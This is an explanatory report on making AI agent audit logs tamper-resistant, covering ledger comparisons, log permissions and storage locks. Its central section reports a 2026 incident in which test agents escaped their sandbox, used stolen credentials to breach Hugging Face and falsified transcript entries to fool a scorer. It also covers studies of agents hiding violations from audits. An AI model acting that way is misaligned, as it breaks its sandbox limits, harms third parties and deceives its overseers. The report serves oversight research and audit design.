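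| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the DeepSeek test, the comparison found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. It did far better than any reader did on the similar set of alterations in the Claude Sonnet 5 runs, and it required no judgement about what looked suspicious.

The false alarms in that test are harder to interpret. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most were flagged because the model-side ledger doesn't contain the last tool output of a run, which never goes back to the model. Dai and colleagues had exempted this output for one format, and extended the exemption to two others after seeing the records. With every exemption in place, the number of false alarms fell to 1, but by then they had fitted the exemptions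 to the records they were testing.

The GPT-5.5 test dealt with this objection. Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the first run, and the comparison wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but these were all tool calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. To check that the rules weren't too lax to flag anything, they also compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different task, and the comparison flagged every one.

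The zero is good evidence for these five formats. An operator using a sixth format should probably expect a number closer to the 37 until somebody has studied its records and written exemptions. But exemptions can hide real changes. In one of the later cline runs, the comparison detected a changed test result, but an exemption for shortened outputs discarded the finding.

The 52 of 56 also needs a small correction. The scoring program that Dai and colleagues had registered couldn't properly read the exported form of opencode's database and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. After they decoded the export, the same comparison found all 8. The total would be 47 of 56 using the program as registered.

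Dai and colleagues also tested whether a model with access to the system's rules could get false entries past it. The model found one weakness. After they corrected it, all 50 further attempts failed, but the corrected check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records.

None of this adds much overhead. The ledger needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, including a full copy of each record. The version that Dai and colleagues built used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept every version. Sending model traffic through the logging program added about a millisecond per call.

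Giving the ledger to the model readers hardly helped them. On the Claude Sonnet 5 runs, the share of faults they named changed by about two points or less. Dai and colleagues didn't ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations, and the models might have done better at that. But on this evidence, an operator that keeps a second record should have a program compare the two records and have people investigate the differences.

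### The model provider's copy as a check

All these results assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To test a way of checking the operator, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 test. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same findings when they used the provider's copies in place of the ledger's.

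This kind of outside evidence takes little extra effort to collect, because the provider already receives the traffic. But Dai and colleagues looked up each copy by its identifier. An auditor who did this with a list of identifiers from the operator could confirm the calls on the list, but wouldn't find any that the operator had left off. To find those, the auditor would need the provider to list every call from the account.

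The outside copy may also be missing. When Dai and colleagues added cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. All the returned copies matched, but more than a quarter of the calls had no outside copy.

Time and contracts limit the check further. OpenAI deletes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, though customers can control some other stored content. If a client complains in June about an email from March, the log may already be gone. OpenAI promises eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it will keep neither prompts nor replies after processing a request. Under this arrangement, it overrides even a customer's instruction to store a response. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*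 (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic differ on this point, so a firm's choice of provider may determine whether the evidence exists.

A firm that handles confidential documents has good reasons to want zero retention, and its clients may insist on it. But those clients would then lose an outside copy that could have protected them. As a compromise, the provider could sign and number a fingerprint of each exchange and keep only the fingerprints. The firm would store the text, and an auditor could check it against the fingerprints. Dai and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

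### What the outside ledger misses

If a harness gives the model a false result and records the same false result, the model-side ledger will contain it too. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in the record. Of 14 runs, 11 had a failed test to misreport. The machine-side exit codes revealed the false reports in all 11, and gave no false alarms in 14 runs where the harness reported accurately. In two runs the fault was still there at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported this from the harness's record alone, but when it also had the ledger, it wrongly reported that the agent had fixed the fault, apparently because the false test result in the ledger made the harness's false report more convincing.

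However, an exit code is a number that usually shows only whether a program succeeded. That was enough for a test that either passes or fails. The ledger has only the exit code for the final tool output of a run, which never goes back to the model. If the document agent's last action is to send an email, the exit code may show that the mail program finished normally, but not who received the message.

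The comparison also ignores instructions recorded as coming from the user. The ledger can show that the harness sent an instruction to the model, but not that a person wrote it. An auditor therefore couldn't use the ledger to check whether an employee approved an email, and would still need something like the authorisation server's log.

What a machine-side recorder captures also depends on where it sits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a recorder placed only at the command line misses the file-reading and editing tools built into many agents, which don't use the command line. The paper therefore adds the agent's own event stream and compares the files before and after each run. The event stream comes from the agent's own software, so it has the same weakness as any harness log. The file comparison avoids that weakness but can't show that an agent read a file without changing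 it.

The tests covered only software repairs lasting no more than seven minutes, all run by a single operator in its own sandbox. In longer runs, a harness is more likely to shorten its history, restart or hand work to another agent, and each of these could cause both new omissions and new false alarms.

### What a larger test would need

A conclusive test would use real deployments at several independent operators, with runs lasting hours or days and work other than programming. It would also have to cover more kinds of event than *Hearsay*, which did not test messages between agents, memory or delegation. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for collecting evidence from groups of agents, places recorders at model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation. It numbers the entries on each channel so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence.

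The test would need a record of what happened that came from neither the harness nor the ledger. Dai and colleagues found SWE-agent's dropped calls by looking at the ledger, so they could not have found an event missing from both records. To test an email agent, researchers could address its messages to mailboxes they control and count what arrives.

Different people should write the rules and choose the faults. Xia and colleagues plan something similar for their own checks. An assessor who hasn't seen the checking software will use a system's documentation to work out what the system should do, and will prepare valid and faulty cases. The faults should include edits that administrators make to a log weeks later, since sealed logs are meant to catch such edits and *Hearsay* hardly tested whether they do.

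Such a test would also need many more unaltered runs. Zero false alarms in 140 unaltered records is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2%, or 20 in every 1,000 runs. The rate could be higher still, because the records come from repeated runs of 14 tasks and aren't fully independent. A busy operator would soon stop investigating alarms if 2% of unaltered runs triggered them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 unaltered runs without a false alarm.

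Most importantly, the researchers would have to count the faults that occur in real use, without anyone planting them. Planted faults show what each method can catch, but not which faults operators most need to catch. If a year of real use produced many edited logs and few events that harnesses failed to record, most operators could reasonably spend their money on seals and outside checkpoints. If many harnesses lost entries as often as SWE-agent did, a second writer would be more useful.

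## Whether agents and operators do alter or withhold evidence

Nobody seems to have counted yet how often agents and operators alter or withhold evidence. The closest substitute is a single incident that two long reports describe in detail. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records that they expected someone to check, and the outside investigators had to rely on evidence that OpenAI supplied.

### The attack on Hugging Face

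In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

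OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July they began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and they found a way to the internet through that server. There they found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

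*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also publicly available.

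Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Its records provided a second account of the attack, written and kept by a company that OpenAI didn't control.

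OpenAI also had earlier evidence, from 27 June, when an alert led its staff to agents that were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop, and better records would not have changed that decision.

### What the agents did to their records

Many of the agents had already obtained their flag by a route the task didn't allow. The published description of ExploitGym led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any such flag, but OpenAI's scorer never made that check. At least 20% of these agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with the transcript.

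Roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries. They expect the real figure to be somewhat higher, because subtler cases would be harder to find. They found no agent that had changed an entry after the system recorded it. Some agents edited logs on their own machines, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a different mechanism wrote. Keeping the record elsewhere therefore protected it against later changes, but gave less protection against entries that were false from the start. Sealing the record would not have protected it against those entries at all.

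According to both reports, the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. That is only slightly reassuring for an auditor, because a false entry meant for a scorer will mislead a person who reads it later just as well.

Other agents could do the same if their operators let them. Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, found that most of the agents they tested could alter their own traces when given full access. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents worked on 20 small coding tasks while the researchers recorded every action in a log the agents could not reach. Some agents still cheated. They almost always recognised in their reasoning that they were breaking a rule, and a third of them considered whether anyone would catch them. Keeping the log out of an agent's reach removes an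 opportunity to tamper with it, but the agent's own report of its work is still a weak safeguard.

These findings don't show how often agents alter or withhold evidence in ordinary deployments. The July agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, many had tasks they couldn't complete, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they were allowed to work. A firm's document agent would probably have fewer reasons to falsify anything, but an operator who gives the agent a target, a task that may be impossible and write access to the log can't rely on that.

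### Who chose the evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

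OpenAI selected the transcripts, finding the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion's steps, such as mentions of Hugging Face's infrastructure. To check what this set missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%.

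For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts by a much simpler rule, similar to one the investigators had proposed. It supplied all 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board's address. The investigators repeated their test on 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in the set, and 93 to the exact action that wrote them.

This is the completeness test from financial auditing. The messages were on the package server, while another system recorded the transcripts. But both came from OpenAI, so the test is better at finding accidental gaps than deliberate ones. It also can't reveal an agent that never wrote to that board. One failure in a sample of 100 is compatible with about 5% of messages having authors outside the set.

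On several other points, the investigators had to take OpenAI's word or could check it only in part.

| Question | What OpenAI supplied or stated | What the investigators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone redacted the transcripts? | It attested that they were unredacted | They noticed no redaction |
| Were the transcripts whole? | It supplied them as recorded | Most lacked a little activity, partly because of machine resets |
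| Was the copy of the message board intact? | It said it made the copy on 20 July | They saw no successful deletion up to 13 July, when the period they could examine ended |
| When did each action happen? | It gave approximate start and end times for each run, and exact times for 20 actions | They estimated the rest |
| Why did the period begin on 26 June? | It said a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day | Outside their scope |

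The gap between 13 and 20 July matters because agents had gained administrator access to the package server by then and could probably have deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they did, since the agents had little reason to. An outside witness with a fingerprint of the board from 13 July could have helped settle whether any messages were deleted.

The investigators estimated the times of events from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in a reply from a website. When they tested this method on known times that they had hidden, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. But most of these estimates were for stretches with many known times. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, so the order of events is uncertain in places.

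There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case its summary didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. They saw no sign that it lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

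This investigation could get at most grade 1 on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed, because OpenAI controlled the logs. A low grade means that accepting the findings requires more trust in the operator, not that they are wrong. The investigation still produced a detailed account that would have been very hard to get any other way.

### Scope and redaction

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Six were close to questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. It also left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' attack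 on OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. Most of what is public about those events comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and their report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers can't see the removed material and judge its importance themselves.

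Some redactions prevent readers from checking the work. The private version of the report quoted over 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators chose which 30. The investigators also calculated that machine resets had lost 7.5% of the agents' activity on the board, but they believe the true figure is about 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons for the lower figure.

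Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor appointed by a regulator would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

OpenAI deserves credit for how it responded when the investigators asked for more. During the first visit, it gave them the full message board, let them interview nine researchers in some depth, and raised the limit on their model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators then offered to work with the existing data and describe the gaps clearly, and OpenAI accepted. But when the investigators noted in their next draft that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack, OpenAI collected a larger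 set and invited them back. They learned that some transcripts contained falsified entries only on the third visit, after running a new search on the larger set.

The limits on access aren't evidence that OpenAI hid anything. Its investigation was still under way, and it said that a complete dataset would take substantial time to rebuild. But the first set of transcripts shows how much an honest selection can leave out. A simple, published search rule is better for both sides because others can rerun it and check whether they get the same records.

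### Two reports on the same logs

The two reports, both published on 26 August, seem to disagree about whether the logs were reliable. OpenAI writes that no tampering attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they guess that a scoring model would have read transcripts of the same kind.

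Both statements could be true. OpenAI's monitors may read a fuller log than the one the investigators received. OpenAI may also have meant that no agent changed an entry after the system had recorded it, in which case the reports agree. Alternatively, OpenAI's review may have missed the cases the investigators found, but this is harder to believe because they sent OpenAI their findings a week before publication. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Someone with access to both logs could settle the matter by comparing the transcripts that contain falsified entries with what the monitors recorded at the same moments.

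That comparison is also worth making because, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. The report describes no tampering with that tool's records.

The models' reasoning was valuable evidence. Both reports describe agents that openly discussed their attempts at deception in their reasoning, and a search of all the transcripts found no agent trying to disguise its reasoning from the scorer. An auditor could therefore compare what an agent had planned with the actions recorded in the log. Operators often won't be able to do this. Agent Flight Recorder, for instance, leaves reasoning out of its log.

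The reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs, so two readers of these records could easily disagree. If the operator alone had read them, the public would have had one explanation and no way to know that the evidence also supported another.

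### When more auditing leads to more hiding

The July agents hid their conduct because they expected a check. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) presents an economic model of this behavior. It starts from the standard theory of law enforcement, in which people break a rule when they gain more from it than they expect to lose in penalties, so inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough. A person can't be fined more than they own, but a company that trains an AI agent writes the agent's objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes.

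In the model, the agent understands how the company audits and scores it. It can follow the rules or break them, and if it breaks them, it can spend effort hiding the evidence. Agents differ, so a level of auditing that deters one may not deter another.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, one agent would gain 3 points from a violation and another would gain 6. The penalty is 20 points. An audit detects 90% of open violations but only 30% of hidden ones, and an agent loses 2 points by hiding a violation.

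| | 10% of runs audited | 30% of runs audited |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 5.4 |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 + 2 = 2.6 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 20 + 2 = 3.8 |
| Agent that would gain 3 | Breaks the rule openly | Obeys |
| Agent that would gain 6 | Breaks the rule openly | Breaks the rule and hides it |
| Chance of catching each violation | 9% | 9% |

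Tripling the audits deters the first agent but leads the second to hide its violations. The company now audits three times as many runs but detects only 30% of the violations in them, down from 90%, so it is no more likely to catch a violation that still happens. If it judged its success by the share of audits that found a violation, it would overestimate the improvement.

A larger penalty can deter the second agent too. If the penalty is 1,400 points and the company audits only 1% of runs, an agent that hides a violation loses 6.2 points on average, more than the 6 it gains. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent, as long as some evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn beforehand which runs the company will audit.

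If the agent can instead erase all the evidence for the same 2 points, no audit will catch the violation. The size of the penalty then no longer matters, and the violation always leaves the second agent 4 points better off. The company has to make erasing evidence harder or the violation less attractive. For example, it could give the agent 5 points for stopping and reporting that the task is impossible, which is more than the 4 points the agent gains by committing the violation and erasing the evidence.

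This theoretical argument for putting the log where the agent can't change it doesn't depend on how often agents misbehave. But as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, Gans and Holden predict behaviour and don't measure a failure rate. They open their paper with the July incident, so that incident can't also count as a test of their model. A more convincing test would compare two groups of agents on the same tasks, with only one group expecting a check.

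Some of what happened in July also fits the model poorly. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do that, unless it thought it had already failed. Penalizing each agent separately may work less well on a group like this.

A separate model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) gives a simple formula for when hiding starts to pay. An agent does better by concealing its cheating than by cheating openly if

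p > c / (d₀ − d_K)

Here p is the share of detections that lead to a penalty, c is what the agent loses by concealing its cheating, and d₀ and d_K are the chances of detecting open and concealed cheating. In the example above, that loss is a tenth of the penalty, so the threshold is 0.1 / (0.9 − 0.3), or about 17%. The second agent therefore cheats openly when the company audits 10% of runs and conceals its cheating when the company audits 30%.

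The same paper proposes a way to detect the change. The company keeps a second monitor that it never uses in training, so agents don't learn to evade it. This monitor should be as good as the first at spotting open cheating and better at spotting concealed cheating. The company looks at the runs that only one monitor flagged. If no agent is hiding anything, each monitor should account for about half of these runs. A clear majority from the second monitor suggests concealment. The test fails if the second monitor is better at spotting open cheating, because it would then flag more runs even if no agent had hidden anything.

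## Who may add, read, correct and delete records

In Gans and Holden's model, audits do not deter an agent that can easily erase all the evidence. An operator can make erasing harder by limiting access to the logs. These limits also determine who can add false entries, read confidential ones, or let records expire before anyone asks for them.

Suppose that the firm's harness and its mail gateway each send entries to a log service in a separate cloud account. The service keeps one log for each writer and locks every entry for a year. The log administrator runs this service and has no part in building the agent. Engineers maintain the harness, a separate mail team maintains the gateway, and the auditor comes from another company. The firm could give them these permissions:

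| | Append | Read | Correct | Delete | Change retention | Hold signing keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harness | Own log | No | New entry in own log | No | No | Own key |
| Second writer (mail gateway) | Own log | No | New entry in own log | No | No | Own key |
| Log administrator | No | Entry numbers, times and sizes | No | After expiry, with a second approver | With a second approver | No |
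| Operator's engineers | No | Harness's log, with client details hidden | New entry in a corrections log | No | No | Personal key for corrections |
| Auditor | No | Everything | No | No | Can request a hold | Public keys only |

The agent's row is the simplest to justify. With read access, the agent could learn what its monitors look for, or repeat one client's details to another. Any other permission would let it hide or disguise what it had done.

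### Clark and Wilson's model

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson introduced the idea that a permission should name a procedure as well as a person. Military rules at the time concentrated on who could read a document. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error, and therefore about who can change a record and how.

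In their model, users can change protected data only by running a procedure, and each permission specifies a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it. The procedure must leave the data valid, check outside input before accepting it, and log enough to reconstruct what it did. For the firm, the log is the protected data and the log service's append routine is the procedure. "Append" in the table therefore means permission to call that routine, not to write to the file. The routine adds each entry's number, time and writer's name, so a faulty harness can't overwrite an old entry or submit a new one under the mail gateway's name.

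The routine can check that an entry has a recipient, but not that the email went to that recipient. Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties to keep records consistent with the world outside the computer. Here, the gateway's separate log serves that purpose.

Their model also covers whoever can edit the permissions, a role the table leaves out. Only the person who certifies a procedure may change the list of who can run it, and that person may not run it. Without such a rule, a cloud administrator could grant themselves delete permission, delete records, and then remove the permission. The firm could let a security officer edit the table but give that officer none of the permissions in it.

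### False entries and too many entries

A writer with append permission can't change existing entries but can add a false one, which an append-only log then protects from change or deletion. Limiting each writer to certain kinds of entry helps a little. Zhao points out that an agent often records its own approvals, so the firm's log service could accept tool calls and results from the harness but accept approvals only from the authorisation server.

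A program can also do damage by adding too many records. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lets each organisation decide, under control AU-5, what happens when logging fails or storage fills up. One of its examples is overwriting the oldest records. With that setting, any program allowed to add records can also delete old ones by adding enough new ones. If the store holds a million entries, an agent stuck in a loop that generates 20 a second will replace all of them in about 14 hours.

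Locking the entries prevents this, but a full store then can't accept new ones. The firm can give each writer a quota, warn someone well before the store fills up, and stop the agent from acting when the harness can't log. Anyone able to flood the log could then stop the agent, though for most firms that would be less harmful than an agent acting without a record. Few rules require these precautions. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has three baselines that draw on NIST's controls. According to FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, only the most demanding baseline, Class D, includes a warning when storage is nearly full, and none includes shutting down when logging fails.

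A limit on an agent's actions doesn't necessarily limit its log entries. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls. The gateway logs both allowed and refused calls, but only allowed calls count toward its rate limit. An agent that kept repeating a refused call could apparently keep adding log entries without reaching the limit.

More writers also make it more likely that two programs will write at the same moment. Jing's shared log silently lost 9.66% of its records this way with two writers and 31.32% with eight. The firm partly avoids this problem by giving the harness and the gateway separate logs, but a harness that runs several agents at once still has to make them take turns writing.

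The log administrator, the engineers and the auditor can't append to either writer's log. None of them saw the email go out, and the firm's own staff might be tempted to fill a gap once a client has complained. An auditor who could add entries might rely on entries they wrote. The restriction is weaker for the engineers, because they write the harness and could change it to log whatever they like under its valid key. Preventing that requires attestation or code review by someone else.

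### Permissions that the agent inherits

An agent can have permissions that nobody meant to give it. On many cloud systems, a program takes on the role of the machine it runs on, and one role can include the permissions of another. Suppose the harness's server has a role that can write to all of the firm's storage, including the log store. A command that the agent runs on that server may have the same access. If so, the agent can add entries and perhaps delete them, even though its row in the table is all "no".

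Kodathala found a related problem when testing two agent programs with the gateway. Both programs still had their own built-in command, file and web tools, and the model used those to carry out the sensitive action without calling the gateway.

Kodathala keeps the policy, the log and any passwords on a host for which the agent has no credentials. The agent refers to a password by a placeholder, and the gateway fills in the real one only after approving the call. The firm could do something similar by running the agent's commands under a separate account, on a machine whose role can't reach the log store. The store's policy should also explicitly deny that account access. Someone should then test this by trying to write, read and delete a dummy record through the agent's tools. Checking the agent's list of permissions isn't enough, because the list may omit inherited ones.

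### Who may read

An agent's log tends to contain the documents the agent worked on, so the firm also needs to limit who can read it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a different view for each role. Developers can see detailed runs and errors, while auditors need the versions of the policy, model and harness, the scope of each credential, and any overrides. A person affected by an action should see only that action, the reason given for it, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

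At the firm, engineers can usually fix a bug without seeing clients' names. The log administrator can see entry numbers and times, which are enough to notice a gap, but can't browse confidential emails or pick out an embarrassing one. The harness doesn't need to read the log because it can keep a separate working copy of the conversation, and anything it could read might reach the agent. A gateway that could read the harness's log might copy from it and stop being an independent source. The auditor reads both logs directly because anyone preparing an export could leave something out.

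### Corrections and signing keys

Suppose the mail tool sent an email to a journalist, but the harness logged the outside lawyer as the recipient, and an engineer finds the bug in April. If the engineer edits the entry, the hash chain breaks unless someone rebuilds it. The auditor also loses the evidence of what the firm's records showed in March. The engineer should instead add a new entry that gives the wrong entry's number, the correct recipient, the evidence for the change, and the engineer's name.

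The original entry has to stay visible because the correction might be wrong. Engineers write in a separate corrections log so that nobody mistakes their account from April for the harness's record from March. The harness and the gateway can add corrections to their own logs, for instance when an email bounces after the mail tool has reported success. The log administrator and the auditor have no first-hand evidence to add. If the auditor disagrees with an entry, they should explain why in the audit report.

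Separate keys keep these accounts apart. If the log administrator held the harness's key, one person could change an entry and sign it again. An engineer with that key could sign an entry the harness never wrote. The harness and the gateway should sign through hardware or a service that never reveals their keys. The auditor needs only the public keys to check the signatures.

### NIST's control for audit records

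NIST's control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records, logging tools and log settings from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. Optional enhancements add more specific rules, four of which are directly relevant to the table.

| Enhancement of AU-9 | Failure it guards against | FedRAMP baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| (2) Store records on a separate system | An intruder takes over the audited system and its logs together | Class D |
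| (4) Let only some administrators manage logging | An administrator under audit blocks or changes the records | Classes C and D |
| (5) Require two people to move or delete records | One person removes evidence alone | None |
| (6) Give some privileged users read-only access | A privileged user deletes records to hide misconduct | None |

A cloud service can meet the AU-9 requirements of even the Class D baseline while letting one administrator delete logs alone. An operator that wants two people to approve each deletion has to ask for it.

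The firm follows all four. Its log administrator can delete entries only after the year is up and with approval from someone on another team. NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder. The engineers can't delete entries because some may be evidence of their own mistakes. A harness or gateway with delete permission might clear its log after a crash. If the auditor could delete entries, the firm could blame the auditor for any that went missing.

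Retention settings need the same protection, because an engineer or program that could cut the retention period from a year to a week could get rid of older records without deleting them directly. The log administrator therefore needs a second approver to change the period, and may shorten it only for future entries. The auditor can request a hold on disputed entries but can't set the period, since keeping data longer has drawbacks for the firm and its clients.

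Small firms may not have enough people for all these roles. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) suggests separate keys, read-only observers or an outside audit service as substitutes. Even if a firm follows the full table, auditors still have to trust the firm. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any append-only log kept in the operator's own systems.

### Locks that an administrator can lift

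With a storage lock, the storage system itself enforces the retention period. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two kinds of lock in Amazon's cloud storage.

| | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delete a record early | Anyone with a special permission | Nobody, including the account's root user |
| Who can shorten the period | Anyone with that permission | Nobody |
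| Who can extend the period | Anyone allowed to set retention | Anyone allowed to set retention |

Governance mode guards against accidents, but only weakly for administrators. Amazon's web console sends the request to override the lock by default, so someone with the special permission can delete a protected record without an extra step. The advantage of allowing overrides is that the firm can fix a mistake, such as logging a medical file that should never have been there.

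Compliance mode also protects against a dishonest administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password. But mistakes then last until the lock expires. If somebody types 100 years instead of one, nobody can shorten the retention period. AWS suggests testing a retention period in governance mode first, and lets customers set minimum and maximum periods. NIST makes a similar distinction for physical media. It counts a recordable CD as write-once, but not a tape cartridge with a write-protection switch.

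Even in compliance mode, closing the AWS account deletes everything in it. Putting the logs in a separate account keeps the agent's role from reaching them, but it also lets the firm close that account without losing anything else. An outside witness could show that the records had existed but couldn't restore them.

The lock also doesn't stop anyone with write access from adding a newer version of a file under the same name. It doesn't block ordinary delete requests, which return a success message and hide the file but leave the locked version in place. Either could mislead an auditor who looks only at current files, so auditors need read access to every version.

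AWS also offers legal holds, which have no expiry date. Any user with the right permission can remove one, so a hold cannot replace compliance mode unless the firm also restricts that permission.

### The dispute over erasure

If nobody can lift the lock on an agent's log, personal data in it cannot be deleted even when someone has a legal right to have it erased. The log may contain details about people who have never heard of the agent. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, and the regulation also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need.

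The argument for keeping everything is that nobody knows in advance which entry will matter, and a client may complain years later. If an agent sent a client list to a journalist, the people on the list would have good reason to ask the firm to delete their details. Deleting them could destroy the evidence of the breach, so the operator might even welcome the request.

But a permanent log is itself a risk, because it gathers confidential material in one place and an intruder who can read it gets all of it. NIST's retention control, AU-11, has organisations keep records until they no longer need them for administrative, legal, audit or other operational purposes. Another NIST enhancement, AU-3(3), limits the personal information in audit records to what a privacy risk assessment identifies, although no FedRAMP baseline includes it. A firm that can never delete anything may also decide to log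 less, which would be worse for auditors than deletion after a year.

Logging less personal data removes part of the conflict. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed mandates, can store a hash in place of a sensitive value. The operator can later reveal the value for an auditor to check against the hash. But a plain hash of an email address offers little privacy, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. Adding a secret random number before hashing prevents this.

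### One erasure request

Encrypting the details that the firm does need to log lets it erase them later without breaking the hash chain. Say that on 10 March the agent emailed a summary about a client, Ms Okafor, to the outside lawyer, and the harness logged this as entry 212. The open part of the entry has its number, the time, the kind of event, the policy version and the approval's reference number. The private part has the recipient, the subject and the attachment's name. The harness encrypts the private part with a random key that it uses for nothing else, and a key store outside the locked log holds that key. The hash chain covers the open part and the encrypted text.

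In June, Ms Okafor asks the firm to erase her data. The firm should then:

1. Confirm her identity, and check that it doesn't need the data for a legal duty or a legal claim, both of which are exceptions under Article 17.
2. Find every entry about her, including those in the mail gateway's log.
3. Get approval from two people on different teams.
4. Have an independent checker compare the recipient and attachment with the approval, and log only the result.
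5. Destroy the key to each private part, along with every backup of it.
6. Add an entry recording the destruction and who approved it, without naming her.

The encrypted text stays in the locked store, but nobody can read it.

| What an auditor may ask about entry 212 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed it since March? | Can check | Can check |
| When did the agent send the email, and under which policy? | Can check | Can check |
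| Who received it, and what was attached? | Can check | Cannot check |
| Did it match its approval? | Can check | Must rely on the checker's result |

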